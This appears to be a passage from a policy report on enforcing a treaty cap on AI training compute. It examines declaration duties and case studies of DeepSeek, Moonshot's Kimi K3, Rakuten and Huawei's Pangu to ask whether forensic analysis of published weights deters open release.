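Somebody still has to detect the training, because a developer that plans to break a training cap will not announce the run, keep honest records for inspectors or deposit the model. It might declare a small run, publish the result and say nothing about a larger one.

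A duty to declare would still make undeclared training easier to punish. A verifier would have to prove only that a run large enough to need declaring took place, and chip purchases, electricity bills or a former employee's testimony might be enough for that. Without the duty, the verifier has to prove that the run exceeded the limit, which may be impossible if the developer has destroyed the logs. Employees would also find it easier to recognise a missing declaration than to work out whether their employer had exceeded a compute limit, particularly if each of them saw only part of the project.

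The penalty for failing to declare would have to be large. A company could treat New York's fines, for example, as a minor cost of training a frontier model. If a treaty set fines that low for failing to declare and high fines for exceeding the cap, it would encourage violators not to declare.

Duties on training would also cover much more private research than duties on release. Developers run many experiments that never become products, and they would have to report the large ones even when they failed. A high enough threshold would exempt most developers. The rest would have to trust inspectors with commercially sensitive records, as they already must when the Commission investigates them under the AI Act.

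All of this works best when a government wants to find violations by its own companies. If the government is running the secret project itself, it will not enforce its declaration rules, and employees who speak to foreigners may face prison. Foreign verifiers would then depend on their own intelligence and whatever access to chips and data centres the treaty gives them.

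## What developers did when their models came under scrutiny

Several developers have faced accusations about their chips, training data or the origin of their models, though none has faced an enforceable cap on training compute. If fear of exposure discourages open release, we would expect some of those developers to have withheld their weights.

| Model | Suspicion | Evidence | Were the weights public at the time? | What the developer did |
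|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | Hidden reuse of Alibaba's weights | Statistics from the published weights | Yes | Denied it and kept publishing |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Training on chips under US export controls | An unnamed US official | No | Published the weights |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (2026) | Unadvertised reuse of DeepSeek-V3 | Published configuration file | Yes | No reported withdrawal |
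| Kimi K3 (2026) | Copying Claude's outputs; using export-controlled servers | US government statements, Anthropic's account records, K3's answers | No | Published the weights five days later |

### DeepSeek V4 and the banned chips

In February 2026, a senior US official claimed DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American export controls bar from China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Reuters did not name the model, but DeepSeek's next flagship was V4.

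The claim remains unproven. The official would not say how the government learned of the chips or how DeepSeek obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. Washington was then deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, so an official who opposed the sale would have had a reason to publicise the allegation.

DeepSeek still published V4's weights. Anyone could already download V4 Pro when DeepSeek launched the official version in August. The company seems to have kept releasing weights, as *JFinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Japanese financial exams, appears to count the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among its open-weight models.

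The official made this accusation before DeepSeek released V4, so keeping the model behind an API would not have prevented it. Any evidence the government had must have come from something other than the published model. Weights are also poor evidence of which chips a developer used, so publishing them added little to DeepSeek's risk. The penalty looked uncertain too, since Stan reported that by June the administration was holding off on blacklisting the company.

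If the official was right, DeepSeek responded to the risk of exposure by removing the technical indicators from its release rather than cancelling it. The hypothesis that forensic analysis discourages open release doesn't account for this possibility. But the official was making a prediction, and nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek removed the indicators.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

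The accusation against Moonshot came while the company could still have changed its release plans. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its API on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 21 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration was examining whether Chinese developers had used American companies' intellectual property. He said it would consider sanctioning companies that had stolen intellectual property or adding them to the Entity List.

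The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot by name. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports his two main claims. The first, about copying, was that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3, through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. The second, about export controls, was that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand.

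Moonshot published the weights after these accusations. Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) dates the release to 27 July, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 26 July, perhaps because of the time difference. Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its software, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

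Moonshot had still not responded publicly to the accusations after releasing K3, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The closest thing to a denial was an employee's joke on X. Randy Xian wrote that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release and K3's. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

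#### How strong the evidence was

Kratsios cited information held by the US government. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers complained that his claims lacked justification. Some also pointed out that a model's outputs are not copyrighted, so distillation might not be theft even if Moonshot had done it.

Some of the evidence was public. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, and asked the US government to act against such distillation. After K3's launch, a screenshot circulated in which the model called itself Claude. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself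 as Claude in a significant share of them. None of this evidence required K3's weights, because Anthropic had its own account records and Greenblatt needed only K3's answers.

Several researchers doubted that distilling Fable could explain K3's abilities. In Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute says that distillation alone could not have produced such a strong model so soon after Fable's release. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues that distillation mainly transfers a model's style, which could explain why K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. He says matching Fable's abilities requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to do through another company's API.

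The 15-day argument is good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. At the chip speed assumed earlier in this report, Moonshot would have needed about 19,000 H100s to train K3 in 15 days on as many tokens as K2. But Kratsios alleged only that Fable had helped, and Moonshot could have used its outputs in a short final stage of training. Fable must also have been available to some users before 12 June, when the US order led Anthropic to disable it, so Moonshot may have had longer than 15 days.

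Moonshot may well have distilled older versions of Claude. Punto Informatico thinks this likely, and Anthropic made its accusation in February, months before Fable's public release. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and puts it about six months behind the best closed models. The Decoder notes that K3 is much weaker in cybersecurity and mathematics than its headline scores suggest, which could also be a sign of distillation.

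The Insider suggested that publishing K3's weights might clarify where the model came from. The weights were unlikely to settle whether Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's outputs, because Claude's weights are private and nobody could compare the two.

#### Why Moonshot may have published

Moonshot had commercial reasons to release the weights on schedule. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve K3 on their own chips. Moonshot had also promised a release date, and missing it just after the accusations would have looked suspicious.

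The threat of sanctions may even have been a reason to publish quickly. Sanctions could have cut off Moonshot's customers and suppliers, but could not have recalled copies of K3 already downloaded. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* cites its technology editor's view that a government cannot stop software at the border. Withholding the weights probably would not have satisfied Washington either. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes an administration defending open models while accusing Chinese companies of theft, so its complaint was about how Moonshot had made K3.

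Moonshot had only five days to reconsider a release it had already announced, so its next flagship is a better test. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, more than three months after the accusations, although it could easily have sold the model only through its API. *JFinBench* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters and found that it scored 3.5 points higher than K3.

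This second release may have exposed more of Moonshot's methods than the first. Morris and colleagues developed a way to recover training data by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but they tested it only on much smaller models. Researchers now have the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, though Moonshot's changes to the attention layers would complicate the comparison. Even so, a company that was very worried about forensic analysis would probably not have published both.

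Moonshot did change its behaviour when new rules threatened its supply of chips. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, in November it dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, the same week the US government announced its restrictions on remote access. American export controls therefore seem to have affected where Moonshot could train its models more than whether it published them.

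### Models whose files revealed their origin

Tracing a model's origins sometimes takes little expertise. The published configuration files for Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model, were enough to reveal that it was built on DeepSeek-V3.

A configuration file usually lists a model's architecture type and dimensions, so anyone can compare it with another model's file in a few minutes. A match does not prove that a developer reused trained weights, because the developer could have copied the design and trained the model from scratch. Comparing the parameters would give much stronger evidence.

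If Rakuten had offered the model only through an API, outsiders could not have seen this file. They might still have suspected a connection from the model's outputs, but publication made it easier to discover. Rakuten published the model anyway, and it may not have regarded the connection as a secret, since DeepSeek allows other companies to build on V3. The discovery was awkward mainly because Rakuten had presented the model as a Japanese achievement.

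The dispute over Huawei's Pangu was more serious because it involved an accusation of concealment. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Within a week, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

HonestAGI measured the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in each layer's attention matrices and compared how it changed from layer to layer in the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would mean the two patterns rose and fell together perfectly. The group treated this as a fingerprint that had survived further training.

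Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, and said it had followed the licence terms for any open-source code it used. A GitHub reply attributed to the Pangu team reported that the same test gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models from different companies. If that is right, a score of 0.927 is suggestive but far from conclusive. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had copied other companies' models, but nobody appears to have confirmed this.

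The Pangu dispute comes closer than the others to a direct test of whether forensic analysis discourages open release. Within days of the model's release, outsiders analysed the published weights, accused Huawei of hiding something and attracted international attention. Huawei still published more Pangu models later in 2025, including one with 718 billion parameters.

Huawei had an unusually strong reason to keep releasing models openly, because it sells AI chips. It presented Pangu as trained on its own Ascend chips, and every outside developer who runs Pangu on them helps it compete with Nvidia. Even proof that Pangu was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B would mainly have damaged Huawei's reputation, because Qwen's Apache licence lets others adapt and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. A company with less to gain from openness might have responded differently.

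### Licences that exclude whole jurisdictions

There is better evidence that domestic law affects the terms on which developers release models. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 does not grant rights over the multimodal models (those that process images as well as text) to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. The 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 had a similar exclusion. Both licences exempted end users of products that other companies built with the models.

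Meta announced in July 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models out of the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. It had recently paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after privacy regulators objected. The exclusion therefore seems to have had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act's compute threshold. It may also have been meant to pressure regulators.

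Other developers have used similar terms. Tencent's licence for several Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Huawei's openPangu licence prohibits use in the EU.

Excluding the EU can reduce a developer's legal duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company still builds the model into a product sold there, that company takes on the model provider's duties. The developer can then publish its weights elsewhere without preparing the documents the AI Act would require.

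But these licences barely reduce the developer's exposure to forensic analysis. A researcher in Singapore can download the weights, examine them and send the results to Brussels. A licence could forbid such analysis, but this would hardly stop a foreign government. The exclusions therefore show that legal risk can change a release, but not that developers fear what examiners might find in the weights.

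These cases also suggest that developers look for the easiest response to a legal problem. Meta could avoid some of its European risk by adding a paragraph to a licence, so it didn't need to withhold Llama 4 from everyone. A licence change would not help a developer that broke a treaty banning training above a compute limit, because the violation would have happened before the developer chose a licence.

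### Withholding weights and disclosing less about them

A developer can publish its weights without fully disclosing how it made them. At K3's launch, Moonshot had not disclosed its training datasets, its training methods or the licence it would use for the weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. After publishing the weights, Moonshot still had not released the full training data or every part of the training process, according to Digital Trends.

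Moonshot reported the number of training tokens for K2 but not on K3's model card. Without that number, which is especially useful for estimating compute, outsiders cannot tell whether K3 is above the EU's compute threshold. There is no evidence that Moonshot omitted it to prevent such estimates, and the company may have had other reasons. Competitors could use the number to work out its methods, and many developers have become more guarded about their data since publishers and authors began suing over copyright.

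Still, a company can make estimates of its model's training compute less certain by not disclosing the number of training tokens. Unlike withholding the weights, this loses the company almost nothing, since customers can use the model without knowing the figure.

A developer that wanted to hide its training compute would therefore probably start by disclosing less, and would withhold the weights only if they were likely to reveal the compute on their own. This might happen with a large dense model, or under a low compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft. Under the EU's higher threshold, disclosure could drop long before any fall in the number of open releases.

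Outsiders can easily miss a change of this kind. Customers and journalists notice when a promised model does not appear, but few people check whether a model card still includes the number of training tokens. Anyone who does notice cannot tell whether the developer was worried about a regulator, a competitor or a copyright lawsuit.

Developers can also alter a model before publishing it. Moonshot and Tencent reportedly removed some cyber capabilities from their models in the autumn of 2026, while China was considering new export controls. Although they were apparently trying to limit misuse or comply with the expected rules, their response resembled the one the US official predicted for DeepSeek, which was to change the release rather than cancel it.

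### Why the motive would be hard to observe

There appears to be no documented case of a developer withholding weights for fear of forensic analysis. Alibaba has repeatedly kept its flagship models closed, but the available explanations concern revenue, competition and safety. The lack of documented cases is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because nobody seems to have searched for them systematically and they would be difficult to find.

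The best-known cases are also a misleading sample. Suppose ten developers each have a hidden violation that their weights would expose, and seven withhold their weights to avoid exposure. Researchers could examine only the three published models, and those releases would suggest that the risk of exposure does not discourage release. The other seven developers would look like ordinary companies selling access through an API.

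A company that withheld a model's weights to avoid forensic analysis would be unlikely to say so, and could cite security or commercial strategy instead. Those reasons might also be true. An executive who already wanted to keep a model closed might count the risk of exposure as one more reason, and no document would then show that it was the deciding factor.

The decision might also leave very little evidence. A company's lawyers could privately advise against publishing a model before the company announces it. Outsiders would then see no cancelled release or change of policy. They would be more likely to learn about the advice from a whistleblower or a lawsuit than from release dates.

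Researchers could still look for indirect signs. For example, if a published method revealed training compute much more accurately in dense models than in sparse ones, developers that feared exposure should become less willing to release dense models than sparse ones. A chip shortage or a fall in API prices would not obviously produce the same pattern. But developers already favour sparse models because they are cheaper to run, so researchers would need good data on releases before and after the method appeared.

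### How far these disputes apply to a treaty

In the two most prominent disputes, publishing the weights probably made little difference to the chance of discovery. The US government accused DeepSeek and Moonshot before their weights were public. It claimed to have other sources of information, and weights reveal very little about chips. Suppose publication raised the chance of discovery by one percentage point and the penalty was worth $5 billion:

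1% × $5 billion = $50 million

A developer would still publish if it expected to gain more than $50 million from doing so. DeepSeek and Moonshot's decisions to publish therefore do not show that developers would publish weights that were likely to expose them.

Pangu and Rakuten AI 3.0 have the opposite limitation. Publication made it much easier to investigate where those models came from, but the penalties were small because the earlier models' developers had already allowed reuse. None of the four cases is a proper test, which would need a violation detectable from the weights but not through an API, and a penalty large enough to threaten the company.

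Accusations of distillation are also a poor guide to disputes over total compute. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained a hypothetical 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens. Training K3 on them once would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, only 0.04 per cent of the EU's threshold. This amount of text could matter a great deal in a later stage of training, but an examiner who proved that Moonshot had used it would learn almost nothing about K3's total training compute.

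Chip disputes have more in common with enforcing a compute treaty. A developer needs chips, electricity and a building whether it is secretly training a model above a legal limit or secretly using export-controlled hardware, so the same kinds of evidence could expose both. Punto Informatico reports that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed requiring data centres to identify customers who carry out large training runs and report what those customers are doing. Such a rule could help investigators with either kind of violation, whether or not the developer published its weights.

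A treaty limiting training compute would also change the role of the developer's own government. In the K3 dispute, China's Ministry of Commerce defended Chinese companies against American accusations. China had made no promise to enforce American export controls or Anthropic's terms of service. If China had signed such a treaty, a company that broke the limit would put China in breach or expose the government's failure to enforce the rules. Chinese officials might then punish the company, or quietly tell it not to publish.

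Moonshot's willingness to publish under the threat of American sanctions is weak evidence of how it would respond to pressure from Beijing. When it published K3 in July 2026, it knew that Xi Jinping had just praised open source in public. A company accused of breaking China's own commitments might have no such support, and the government could stop the release before outsiders had examined the model.
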